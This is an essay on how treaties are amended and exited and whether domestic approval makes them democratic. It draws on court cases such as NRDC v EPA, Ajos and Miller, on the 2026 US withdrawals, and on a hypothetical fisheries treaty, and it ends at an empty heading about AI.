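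Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it unless the treaty sets a different rule, as many do. The usual defence of such rules is that anyone who approves a treaty also approves its procedure for changing it. This is convincing if people could foresee roughly what the procedure would produce, but much less so otherwise.

### Ways to change a treaty without a new vote

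Amendment by majority is the most drastic way to change a treaty, because it can bind a country whose parliament rejected the change. An amendment to the United Nations Charter binds every member once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it.

Under tacit acceptance, a change binds each state that does not object before a deadline. Governments adopted this method for ship safety after the older one failed. The 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment formally, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 entered into force. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose combined fleets make up at least half the world's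 merchant tonnage. A state that objects in time need not be bound by the amendment, even if it takes effect for others.

The weakness of tacit acceptance is that the government usually decides whether to stay silent. A parliament that opposes a change must learn of it before the deadline and persuade ministers to object. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks work in much the same way. In July 2025 the US administration rejected amendments to these rules without a vote in Congress, and another administration could have accepted the amendments by not objecting.

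Many treaties put technical details in an annex that is easier to change than the main text. The convention on trade in endangered species lists protected animals and plants in appendices, which a two-thirds majority of the parties voting can change. A country that does not want to apply a new listing has 90 days to enter a reservation.

Courts and councils can also change what a treaty requires by interpreting it. In 1999 NATO's members adopted a strategy that included military operations in crises where nobody had attacked a member. A left-wing group in the Bundestag argued that this amended the 1949 treaty, so parliament had to approve it by statute. Germany's constitutional court disagreed in 2001, holding that the strategy developed the treaty without amending it. Interpretation is hard to distinguish from amendment, and governments have an interest in describing a change as interpretation.

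### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has one procedure for adding new chemicals and another for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment added HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs in many uses but warm the climate. It therefore went to the US Senate, which consented by 69 votes to 27 in 2022.

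The parties can tighten an existing limit by making an "adjustment". They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries agree. It binds every party six months after the depositary circulates it, and no party can opt out.

Under this division, the choice of chemicals requires domestic approval, but the parties decide how fast to phase them out. The speed can matter more than the choice. A 1992 amendment brought the pesticide methyl bromide under the treaty but only froze production and use in industrial countries at 1991 levels. A 1997 adjustment required those countries to stop by 2005, so American strawberry growers who could manage under the freeze faced a ban.

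### NRDC v EPA: are later decisions law at home?

The ban allowed exemptions for "critical uses", in amounts to be agreed by the parties at their meetings. For 2005 the United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The parties deadlocked, then held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 and allowed 8,942 tons. Of this, 7,659 tons could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

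The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put these amounts into a rule. The parties had also agreed that countries would permit new production only if existing stocks could not meet the need, and only after taking every feasible step to reduce use. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because it thought EPA had ignored these conditions. American stocks appear to have been at least as large as the whole allowance for the year. NRDC's expert expected the new production to cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

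Congress had told EPA to grant exemptions only as far as the Protocol allows. NRDC argued that because the Protocol leaves exemptions to the parties, their decisions must limit what EPA can do under American law. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument. Judge Raymond Randolph saw serious constitutional problems in treating the decisions as law, because Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He imagined a treaty to save fuel whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and wrote that nobody would think this had changed American law.

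The court read the treaty as an agreement to agree later, and so avoided deciding whether Congress may delegate power in this way. On that reading, the decisions were political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the ruling did not cover the judgments of international tribunals. Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts either.

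Randolph's comparison with a speed limit is not quite fair. His imaginary treaty does not specify how to save fuel, whereas the Protocol bans methyl bromide except to the extent that the parties permit it. If EPA had allowed more new production than the parties had agreed, it would arguably have violated the text of the treaty. The court was more persuasive about the conditions, which appear nowhere in the Protocol.

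The ruling protects Americans from rules that nobody they elected has voted for. But American officials had taken part in the meetings that set the conditions, so the ruling also lets the executive branch do less at home than it agreed to abroad.

Congress can control later changes more directly. Its 1990 law on the Protocol defines the treaty as including any adjustments to it, which comes close to the delegation that worried the court. But after the 1997 adjustment, Congress tied the American phase-out of methyl bromide to the international schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. A stricter schedule adopted later would still bind the United States internationally, but it would not change this part of American law without a new act of Congress.

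### Germany: a programme that parliament can define

American judges considered what force a later decision has in domestic law. German judges have also asked whether parliament knew clearly enough what it was approving. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the statute approving the Lisbon Treaty but barred Germany from ratifying until parliament had more control over how the EU's powers would develop.

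The court reasoned that when the people do not vote on a treaty, its democratic basis depends on parliament taking responsibility for it. Parliament therefore cannot give an international body a "blanket empowerment", and the programme it approves must be "sufficiently precise". The judges accepted that an approving statute can only outline a programme, since nobody can foresee everything European institutions will do, but they did not accept that the EU could decide the extent of its own powers.

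Several clauses in the Lisbon Treaty allow changes without the usual ratification. Under a "bridging clause", for example, governments can move a subject from unanimity to majority voting. The general bridging clause lets any national parliament stop such a change by objecting within six months. Germany's Constitutional Court found this safeguard inadequate. A German minister may agree to the change only after parliament has passed a statute, so parliament's silence does not count as approval. A simpler form of approval is enough where the treaty already defines the subject well.

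Parliament passed the necessary law in September 2009, and Germany ratified the treaty the same month. The court also kept the power to declare EU measures inapplicable in Germany if they clearly exceed what parliament approved. It first used this power in 2020, against a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank.

The German court was stricter about the loss of a veto than the Danish Supreme Court was in its own Lisbon case, and more convincing. The German judgment is less persuasive where it lists subjects on which Germany must keep substantial room to decide, including criminal law, the armed forces, taxes, welfare and schools. The constitution contains no such list, and it is unclear why judges should write one rather than the Bundestag.

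### Denmark: the Ajos case

In May 2009 the Danish company Ajos dismissed a 60-year-old man who had worked there for 25 years. He would normally have received severance pay, but Danish law made an exception for employees who could draw a pension from their employer. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice found, in another case, that this exception conflicted with an EU directive on age discrimination. A directive does not by itself bind a private employer, but since 2005 the EU court had recognized an unwritten principle against age discrimination. In April 2016 it told the Danish judges to set the exception aside under that principle if they could not interpret it to fit EU law.

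The Danish Supreme Court refused to apply the EU principle, so Ajos did not have to pay, as the court's *The relationship between EU law and Danish law* (2016) explains. Eight of the nine judges accepted that the EU court decides what EU law requires. But whether an EU rule applies directly in Denmark depends on the Danish law of 1972 on joining the Communities, which parliament has amended for each new treaty. That law covers treaty provisions, but the EU court had derived the principle from other international texts and the constitutional traditions of the member states, without pointing to a particular treaty article. The majority concluded that Danish judges would exceed their powers if they used the principle to override a Danish statute.

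Jytte Scharling, who dissented, pointed out that the EU court's habit of developing the law was part of the debate before Danes voted to join in 1972. She also noted that Parliament did not exclude the principle when it amended the accession law in 2008, three years after the EU court announced it. The majority replied that the 2008 amendment dealt only with the Lisbon Treaty and that its explanatory papers did not mention the ruling.

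*Legal Disintegration?* (Madsen, Olsen and Šadl, 2017) called the judgment an example of defiance. The judgment weakens the assurance that a right under EU law means the same in every member state. The majority was probably right not to treat parliament's silence as approval, since nothing suggests that members had considered the ruling. But Scharling had a good argument, because the court's own Maastricht judgment reserved such refusals for clear cases and reasonable judges disagreed about this one.

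### Leaving under international law

If a treaty has changed beyond what people approved, a country may want to leave it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that has this right must give at least twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN replied that withdrawal required the consent of every other party.

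An exit clause may also give a state less freedom than it appears to. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, at the start of 2016, but under the treaty's terms, investments made before then remain protected for another twenty years.

None of these articles requires a vote at home. Other states can generally rely on a notice of withdrawal from a president or foreign minister, as they can on a signature, so domestic rules matter a great deal.

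### Who decides at home

The US Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan under its one-year notice clause. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without a majority opinion. According to Climate Home News' *Legal experts say Trump could quit Paris pact*, four justices thought the question was political and not for the courts to decide, and one thought the president had the power to end this treaty. Justice Lewis Powell wanted courts to wait until Congress as a body had opposed the president.

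US presidents have treated the dismissal of court challenges as permission to withdraw from treaties on their own. A court dismissed one such challenge when President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, report that most legal scholars now accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if its terms allow withdrawal and Congress has set no limits. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, disagrees. Under his "mirror image" rule, which no court has adopted, leaving a treaty requires the approval of Congress or of two thirds of the Senate, much as joining does.

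British ministers can also normally leave treaties without Parliament's approval, and the procedure for laying treaties before both Houses does not apply to withdrawal. In the *Miller* case of January 2017, the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that they could not leave the EU this way. A 1972 act had made EU law a source of British law and given people rights under it. Leaving would remove those rights, and ministers cannot change domestic law on their own.

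Voters had chosen to leave the EU in June 2016, by 51.9 percent to 48.1. The court held that this result had great political importance but did not authorize ministers to give notice of withdrawal, because the referendum law had not specified what would follow. Parliament then passed an act allowing the prime minister to notify the EU, which she did in March 2017. Few members were willing to defy the result by then, but the case established that ministers could not use a referendum to bypass Parliament.

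A South African court went further a month later. The government had not asked parliament before notifying the UN in October 2016 that South Africa was leaving the International Criminal Court. The constitution requires parliament to approve such a treaty before it can bind the country, but does not mention withdrawal. The High Court in Pretoria held that leaving required the same approval and ordered the government to revoke its notice. The government did so in March 2017, before the one-year notice period had run out.

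The British ruling depends on a treaty's effect on domestic law, so it does not protect a military alliance that Parliament has never written into a statute. The South African rule protects every treaty that needed parliament's approval, so it better serves popular authorization.

### The law on leaving NATO

In December 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also barred him from spending money on a withdrawal without that approval.

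A president who wanted to leave NATO anyway could argue that the law is unconstitutional. The Justice Department took this position in 2020 on the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. Congress had required about four months' notice before a withdrawal, and the department said this interfered with the president's exclusive powers. But withdrawing from NATO despite the law would at least create the open conflict between Congress and the president that Powell had found missing in 1979. It might be hard to find someone whom the courts would allow to sue.

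### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of which belong to the UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) described the bodies as no longer serving American interests. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention's rules on withdrawal.

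Many of these exits are not withdrawals from a treaty. A state cannot resign from UN Water or the UN's economics department, and the memorandum defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, however, is a treaty, which the Senate approved without opposition in 1992. It is the basis for the annual climate negotiations and the Paris Agreement.

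The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), and will cease to be a party on 27 February 2027. It had already left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference in Antalya in November, but Democratic members of Congress attended as observers and promised that the country would return (Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*).

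International law makes it easy to return. A country becomes a party to the convention 90 days after it deposits the necessary document, and can then join the Paris Agreement in another 30. The dispute is about who in Washington would have to agree. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith argue in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the Senate's 1992 consent remains valid unless the Senate repeals it, so a future president could rejoin without a new vote. Nevitt and Patel agree, noting that the Senate did not limit its consent to one uninterrupted period of membership.

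A new Senate vote would probably fail. In News' *America is not only back, we are all in* (2026), Representative Yassamin Ansari expects the Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, 11 short of two thirds. Republicans want to make such a vote compulsory. In January, Senator John Barrasso and 23 colleagues introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3713* (2026), that would require the Senate's consent to enter or re-enter any international climate agreement. E&E News' *Senate Republicans shrug off Trump UN climate withdrawals* reports that Republican lawmakers had largely been unconcerned by the president's decision to leave a treaty the Senate had approved. They seem to care more about the Senate's role when the country is joining an agreement than when it is leaving one, and Democrats are tempted to do the reverse.

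The argument for rejoining is a sound reading of the 1992 resolution, but the resolution would be weak popular authorization. By 2029 the vote would be 37 years old, and a president elected since then would have chosen to leave. It is also odd for a single Senate vote to let successive presidents leave and rejoin a treaty indefinitely. Ansari told reporters that the reversals had done "severe damage" to other countries' trust.

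### Should leaving need the same approval as joining?

Requiring a vote on withdrawal prevents one person from undoing what a legislature or the public decided. It also makes the country a more reliable partner, since other governments can expect a treaty to outlast a change of president. This may matter most for treaties whose benefits take decades to arrive, because a government that leaves can save money now while its successors bear the losses.

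On the other hand, there is less reason to make leaving a treaty difficult, because joining restricts later majorities and leaving usually frees them. Requiring the same vote to leave as to join can also let a minority decide. If the United States needed two thirds of the Senate to leave a treaty, 34 senators could keep the country in it against the wishes of the president, the House and the other 66 senators. Koh's rule and the NATO law both avoid this by accepting an ordinary act of Congress instead, although the president could still veto an act that kept the country in.

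An ordinary majority in parliament seems the best general rule for leaving a treaty. It requires a public debate and a recorded vote, and it does not let a minority block withdrawal. Governments sometimes need to act faster, for example when a partner has broken the treaty, but most treaties require months of notice, which leaves time for a vote.

Parliament has a weaker claim to withdraw from a treaty on its own when voters approved it directly. In 1975, 67 percent of British voters chose to stay in the European Communities. If Parliament had later left without another referendum, it would have replaced a clear popular decision with its own judgment, much as the French parliament did when it approved the Lisbon Treaty. The Swiss decree of 1920 on the League of Nations avoided this by requiring a popular vote to leave as well as to join. That rule is fair to the original voters, but it may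 be hard to justify fifty years later, when most of them are dead and a parliamentary majority has recently been elected on a promise to leave.

### Expiry dates, review votes and mandates

A treaty can also require fresh consent from time to time, so that the question of leaving comes up even if no government proposes it. The simplest method is an expiry date. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. Russia's parliament voted to approve the extension in 2021. The US Senate did not vote, because the text it had approved in 2010 already allowed the extension. The treaty expired in February 2026.

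Expiry costs the most in reliability. Suppose that two countries must each renew a treaty every five years and that each has a 90 percent chance of doing so every time. For the treaty to last twenty years, both must renew it three times:

0.9⁶ = 53 percent

The figures are invented and treat each decision as independent. A company that needs twenty years to recover the cost of a cleaner factory might not build it given those odds. A government can also threaten not to renew in order to win concessions on something else.

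A review is less disruptive if the treaty continues unless someone acts. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 lasts sixteen years, but the three governments hold a joint review in the sixth year and can extend it for another sixteen. If one government declines, the agreement continues and the three meet every year, so businesses have up to a decade's warning before it expires. But the heads of government confirm the extension, and the treaty does not require them to ask their legislatures.

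Voters have occasionally taken part in reviewing a treaty already in force. Switzerland's agreement with the EU on free movement had an initial term of seven years, and in February 2009, 59.6 percent of Swiss voters approved its continuation and its extension to Bulgaria and Romania. Unlike voters at a first vote, they knew how the agreement worked in practice, but refusing was also harder because employers and hundreds of thousands of residents had come to rely on it.

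Governments can also give up a scheduled chance to reconsider a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provided for a conference after 25 years in force to decide how long it should continue. Countries without nuclear weapons could have asked for another fixed term and kept some leverage over disarmament. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which made it more dependable but left no set date for deciding again whether to continue it.

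Parliamentary mandates apply to individual decisions made under a treaty rather than to the whole treaty. Before an important EU meeting, Danish ministers explain their negotiating position to the Folketing's European Affairs Committee, and can go ahead unless members representing a majority of the parliament object. Elected members can therefore influence a rule before it binds the country, which tacit acceptance seldom allows. The treaty stays in force, so partners lose little long-term security. But mandates make bargaining slower and less flexible, since a minister who reaches the limit of the mandate must go back to the committee, and other governments may learn how far Denmark will go. Ministers can reduce both problems by asking for a loose mandate, but the committee then has less control over what they agree to.

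## Arguments over whether approval at home makes a commitment democratic

Critics can call a treaty commitment undemocratic even when the country approved it exactly as its constitution requires. Some argue that voters cannot control what happens under the treaty afterwards. Others object that people abroad had no vote.

Calder and eleven other countries agree to close a shared fishing ground for twenty years so that its cod can recover. During that time a joint commission will set each country's catch in the surrounding waters by majority vote, and no country may leave. All twelve must approve the treaty. In Calder's referendum 4 million people vote and 52 percent say Yes, though most fishing towns vote No. Canneries in Mirel, a country outside the treaty, will lose most of their supply, and nobody there has a vote.

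### Governments as agents of their people

The philosopher Thomas Christiano would regard Calder's approval as binding, under certain conditions. In his view, a way of making decisions is legitimate if people have a duty to follow the decisions whatever their content. A promise to meet a friend for lunch creates a duty to go, even though there was no duty to have lunch before. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) argues that consent by representative states can create such duties between countries. His main reason is that the state is still by far the best means of making large-scale power accountable to ordinary people. International campaign groups help, but they do not make the decisions.

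He adds that a country's laws, economy and welfare system have developed together, so rules imposed from outside may not fit them. Countries that consent to a rule can work out how to fit it in. And since nobody is sure how to solve most global problems, countries should be free to try different solutions.

Christiano attaches four conditions. The government must be highly representative of its people, and experts who fill in the details must stay within limits set by the parties. Countries must negotiate fairly. If a powerful neighbour had threatened to ruin Calder's trade unless it signed, the 52 percent would mean much less. Finally, a country has less freedom to refuse a treaty that serves an aim all countries have a duty to pursue, such as peace or avoiding environmental catastrophe.

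A country that stays out of such a treaty, or leaves it, owes the others an explanation within the bounds of reasonable disagreement. It may not reject the great majority of scientific opinion, free-ride on other countries' efforts, or insist on a rival plan that would wreck a workable one. If it does, the others may pressure it and in some cases coerce it. If Calder had voted No because people doubted that a closure would bring back the cod, that could have been a good enough reason, provided that Calder proposed an alternative, but hoping to keep fishing while everyone else stopped would not have been.

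This test is hard to apply to a referendum because ballots do not record reasons. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, leaves the judgment to the community of states, while admitting that powerful countries might use such pressure to impose their will. This is the more serious problem, because the governments that wanted a Yes would be deciding whether a No was reasonable. European leaders were in much the same position after Irish voters rejected the Nice and Lisbon treaties.

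The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik also thinks that elected governments can give international decisions a democratic basis, but he argues from how existing democracies work. In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004), he objects that critics compare international bodies with an ideal that no country meets. Citizens have little time for politics and leave many decisions to officials. He thinks this is often justified, because some subjects need experts and some rights need protection from majorities. Small, organized groups can also defeat a larger public, as when protected producers keep prices high for everyone else. In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue that international bodies can even improve democracy at home by restraining such groups.

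His main example is the EU, where national ministers act under instructions from governments that voters can remove. EU officials are most independent in fields such as central banking, which national democracies also shield from elections. On this approach, Calder's fisheries commission is acceptable if it would be sensible for Calder to leave catch limits to specialists in its domestic policy.

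The comparison leaves out how easily a country can change its mind. Calder's parliament could take back control from a domestic fisheries agency next year, but it cannot take back control from the commission for twenty years. The EU also had safeguards that the commission lacks. When Moravcsik was writing, ordinary EU laws needed between 70 and 100 percent of the governments' weighted votes, whereas seven of the twelve fishing countries can outvote Calder. He himself doubted that his favourable verdict would extend to other organizations, because it depends on governments being influential, democratic and technically competent. He makes a good case for the EU, but it does not show that indirect control is enough everywhere.

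### How far voters' control reaches

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought approval at home was not enough to make a commitment democratic. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he concluded that an international organization "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens of democratic countries already find it very hard to control their own government's foreign policy, so Dahl saw no reason to expect them to do better in an organization they share with citizens of other countries. Proper control would need something like national party competition, with candidates seeking international office and an international public debate.

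In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that at some point in a chain of delegation, the effect of the popular will becomes "merely nominal". Calder's voters elect a parliament, which supports a minister, who instructs a delegate, who has one vote in twelve on a commission that relies on its scientific staff. Every step is lawful, and anyone can trace the line of authority back to the voters. But a voter who wants a different catch limit must help change the government, and the new delegate must then persuade at least six other countries.

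This argument is strong when applied to the commission's yearly decisions but weak when applied to the closure of the fishing ground, which voters could read about and reject. One can also accept Dahl's conclusion and still want Calder to join, as long as nobody calls the commission a democracy.

In *Should International Law Be Part of Our Law?*, the law professors John McGinnis and Ilya Somin (2006) also complain of a democratic deficit, but mostly in "raw" international law, their term for law that no legislature has approved. It includes customary law, which comes from what states generally do out of a sense of legal obligation. Many of the states that shaped it were dictatorships, and courts have long relied on legal scholars to tell them what it requires. The table shows how McGinnis and Somin compare it with other kinds of law.

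| | Lawmakers answer to voters | Lawmakers answer little or not at all to voters |
|---|---|---|
| Easier for the public to follow | Domestic legislation | Domestic judicial review |
| Harder for the public to follow | Ratified international law | Raw international law |

They write that the Senate's approval of a treaty "obviates" the deficit they find in raw law, and McGinnis (2022) again argues that international law should apply to Americans only through a treaty or a statute. On their view, then, a commitment needs little more than approval at home to be democratic, and Calder's treaty qualifies.

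Their own table overstates how accountable politicians are for the treaties they approve if those treaties are hard to follow, because voters cannot punish politicians for something they do not notice. The commission's decisions are even harder to classify. No elected official in Calder approves the catch limit for year twelve, and the objections to raw law seem to apply to that limit unless the original vote covered it. The American judges in the methyl bromide case had the same worry about later decisions under the Montreal Protocol.

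### Judging an institution by what it does

Buchanan and Keohane think that a vote at home is normally necessary but never sufficient. They reject the older view that any state's consent is enough, because a dictatorship has no legitimacy to pass on and a rule that every state must agree would give tyrants a veto. Consent from democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy has little choice about joining a body like the World Trade Organization, so its consent is not fully voluntary.

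They therefore require continuing consent from democracies that respect rights, though they allow exceptions. A body that exists to prevent unjust wars does not lose its authority because a democracy that is fighting one objects to it. They also judge the institution itself in three ways:

- Minimal moral acceptability means that it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence.
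- Comparative benefit means that it achieves something countries could not otherwise get, and that no practicable alternative would do much better.
- Institutional integrity means that its conduct roughly matches its own rules and stated goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food in the 1990s, failed badly here. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

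Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these standards, so Buchanan and Keohane put great weight on openness. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car, so that buyers can reasonably assume the worst.

For Calder, this moves attention from the referendum to the years after it. By year eight, people should be able to find out whether the cod are recovering, how the commission set the limits and whether all the fleets are obeying them. If the commission refused to publish its stock surveys, that alone would be a reason to doubt its authority, however many people had voted Yes. Twenty years without another vote is also hard to reconcile with continuing consent. Buchanan and Keohane suggest in a footnote that countries might have to reaffirm such treaties periodically.

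Christiano objects that they never explain why anyone should obey an institution just because it has issued a rule. If an institution tends to do good, one could follow its good rules and ignore the others. But their paper does give a reason to obey, which is that these institutions can reliably deliver their benefits only if members treat the rules as binding in advance. This is convincing for catch limits, because the cod would not recover if each fleet kept only to the limits it agreed with. It is less convincing for rules that would still work if a few members ignored them.

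### People who are affected but have no vote

None of this gives the cannery workers in Mirel a say. Many scholars hold the "all affected principle", that everyone significantly affected by a decision should be able to take part in it. Koenig-Archibugi notes in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* that applying the principle consistently seems to give virtually everyone in the world a say on any proposal. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and nobody knows that before the vote. Closing the fishing ground would hurt the canneries, while leaving it open might ruin coastal villages in other countries whose residents have never heard of Calder.

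A worldwide vote is not practical either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that there is no global public used to debating common problems, and that many states are not democratic and so could not represent their people in a world federation.

Christiano would give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake, and he expects states to bargain on their behalf. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, objects to the way this model passes consent from individuals to states and then from states to organizations. Christiano takes the objection to be that democratic governments are inherently biased towards their own citizens. He agrees that rich democracies have failed poorer countries badly, but he denies that they must. Protests against the Vietnam War came partly from concern for people abroad, and countries differ a good deal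 in how much aid they give. This is true, but Mirel can still only hope that Calder's voters will be generous.

McGinnis and Somin answer differently for the United States, arguing that the dominant power has strong incentives to provide goods that benefit everyone, so American law tends to help foreigners too. But they say that in some cases, such as overfishing, even the United States would not limit itself unless other countries did the same. Their argument also does not apply to the neighbours of a country like Calder, which is too small to have such incentives.

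The complaint is fair, but it is not specific to treaties. Calder could close its own waters by ordinary statute and put the same people out of work without asking anyone abroad. A reasonable minimum would be for the twelve governments to hear Mirel before they vote, publish a reply and consider compensation. Mirel would still have no vote, but it would get more than most affected outsiders do.

### When a small electorate can stop a large one

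People outside a country may also suffer from its No. The 862,000 Irish people who voted No to Lisbon in 2008 held up the treaty for the whole EU. As a share of its population of almost 500 million, they were roughly:

862,000 ÷ 500,000,000 = 0.17 percent

The figure is misleading because it compares votes in one country with a population that includes children and, above all, people who were never asked their view. After the French and Dutch "no" votes of 2005, nobody can assume that the other 99 percent of Europeans wanted the treaty.

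Pooling votes across borders would not obviously be fairer. Christiano imagines China and Vietnam deciding their treaties by a majority of their combined citizens. Each person would have an equal vote, but the Vietnamese would have almost no control over the laws they lived under. If each country had one vote instead, people in small countries would have far more influence than people in large ones.

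Unanimity avoids both problems, but it lets a small share of voters in one country block a treaty for everyone else. If just over 80,000 of Calder's Yes voters had voted No, they would have stopped a treaty for the roughly 200 million people of the other eleven countries. Besson and Marti consider states the institutions best organized to represent their peoples, but they still describe the need for every state's equal consent as a "double bind" for anyone who wants international organizations to be both effective and legitimate.

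A country's right to stay out of a treaty is easier to defend than a right to stop others from going ahead. Treaty drafters can often grant the first without the second. The Fiscal Compact of 2012 could take effect once twelve euro-area countries had ratified it, so Irish voters were deciding only for Ireland. But this does not always work. If a treaty were meant to close a fishing ground, the other countries would gain little by closing it without the country that had the largest fleet, so that country's voters would have a veto whatever the treaty provided.

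### Referendum or parliament

Because only 52 percent voted in favour, some people in Calder will say that parliament should have decided instead. The best argument for a referendum is that voters make the decision themselves. Members of parliament may share a view of foreign affairs that most of the public does not, as happened in Denmark over the Maastricht Treaty. A direct vote is also harder to reverse quietly, because the government must explain the reversal to the people who voted.

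Moravcsik opposes referendums on most EU business. He argues that the subjects that matter most to European voters, such as health care, schools and pensions, remain largely national, so people have little reason to study what the EU does. He called the first Irish vote on the Nice Treaty a debacle, but surveys suggest that Irish voters did act on their views about Europe. His argument also depends on the subject, since people in Calder's fishing towns would already have reason to learn about cod.

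A parliament can take account of how strongly people feel. In a referendum on a fisheries treaty, a trawler captain whose livelihood is at stake has one vote, the same as someone inland who mildly favours conservation. Members of parliament from the coast can offer to support the treaty in return for a compensation fund. They can also put their reasons on record, whereas a referendum produces only a vote total. On Christiano's theory this matters a great deal, because a country that refuses an important treaty owes the other countries an explanation.

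Parliaments are good at protecting organized minorities, but they do not necessarily protect minorities in general better than referendums do. If trawler owners finance the governing party, parliament may block a fishing closure that would benefit almost everyone else, and a referendum would then be the better safeguard. A minority that is scattered, poor or disliked may lose under either procedure, and needs rights that courts will enforce.

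For a treaty that nobody can leave for twenty years, it seems best to use both parliamentary ratification and a referendum, as Ireland does. Parliament can settle the compensation and examine the commission's powers, and voters can then accept or reject the result. A routine treaty with a short notice period does not justify the expense of a referendum, so parliament can approve it alone.

### Should it take more than a majority to bind successors?

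A higher threshold is the usual remedy for a close vote with long consequences. Some of the people whom Calder's treaty binds are still at school, or not yet born. If adults vote for about sixty years and the population is steady, a third of the electorate will have changed by the twentieth year. Even if every adult had taken part in the referendum, the share of the electorate in that year who had voted Yes would be only:

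52 percent × ⅔ = 35 percent

Supporters of a supermajority argue that people who commit others for so long should have to show broad agreement, and that a 52 percent vote could easily have been 49 percent a month later. Requiring 60 percent or two thirds would make a passing mood less likely to decide the matter, and would force supporters of the commitment to win over some of the fishing towns. Moravcsik (2002) counts supermajority rules among the checks that make the EU legitimate, because they require wide support for its decisions. McGinnis and Somin use a related argument to defend judges who strike down American laws, on the grounds that those judges enforce a constitution that supermajorities adopted.

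Opponents reply that the rule does not treat voters equally. If a treaty needs two thirds of the vote, each No vote counts for as much as two Yes votes. They add that the rule protects only those minorities that prefer things as they are. Suppose that a few islands in Calder depend on cod and will have to be abandoned if the stock collapses. The islanders are also a minority, but the higher threshold makes it harder for them to get help.

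Rejecting the treaty would also bind the next generation, because no later majority could restore the cod if they disappeared in year six. One possible answer is that a state needs more justification for imposing a new burden than for leaving things alone. This has some force, because the closure would end people's livelihoods by a deliberate public act. But keeping the ground open involves state action too. Calder licenses boats, enforces fishing rights and keeps foreign fleets out, and these laws have winners and losers.

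It helps to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of approving a bad treaty, B the cost of rejecting a good one, and p the probability that the treaty is good. Approval has the lower expected cost if:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If both mistakes cost the same, it is enough for the treaty to be more likely good than bad, which corresponds loosely to a simple majority. If approving a bad treaty would be three times as costly, one should be at least 75 percent confident. If rejecting a good one would be three times as costly, 25 percent is enough. (A share of the vote is not a probability, so these figures do not translate directly into thresholds.)

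Anyone who defends a supermajority because a mistaken Yes would do harm should also accept a threshold below half when a mistaken No would be worse, but hardly anyone does. Voters would probably not accept a treaty that most of them had opposed, and governments would exaggerate the dangers of rejecting a treaty to get the lower threshold.

The case for a supermajority is therefore strongest when a country cannot easily leave the treaty and could safely join later if it refused now. Calder meets the first condition but not the second. A better way to protect its younger citizens would be to approve the treaty by a simple majority and vote again after ten years, when they could judge the results. The other eleven countries would have to agree to this, and their fishing fleets would give up their catch based on a ten-year promise instead of a twenty-year one.

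## International commitments and public votes on AI so far

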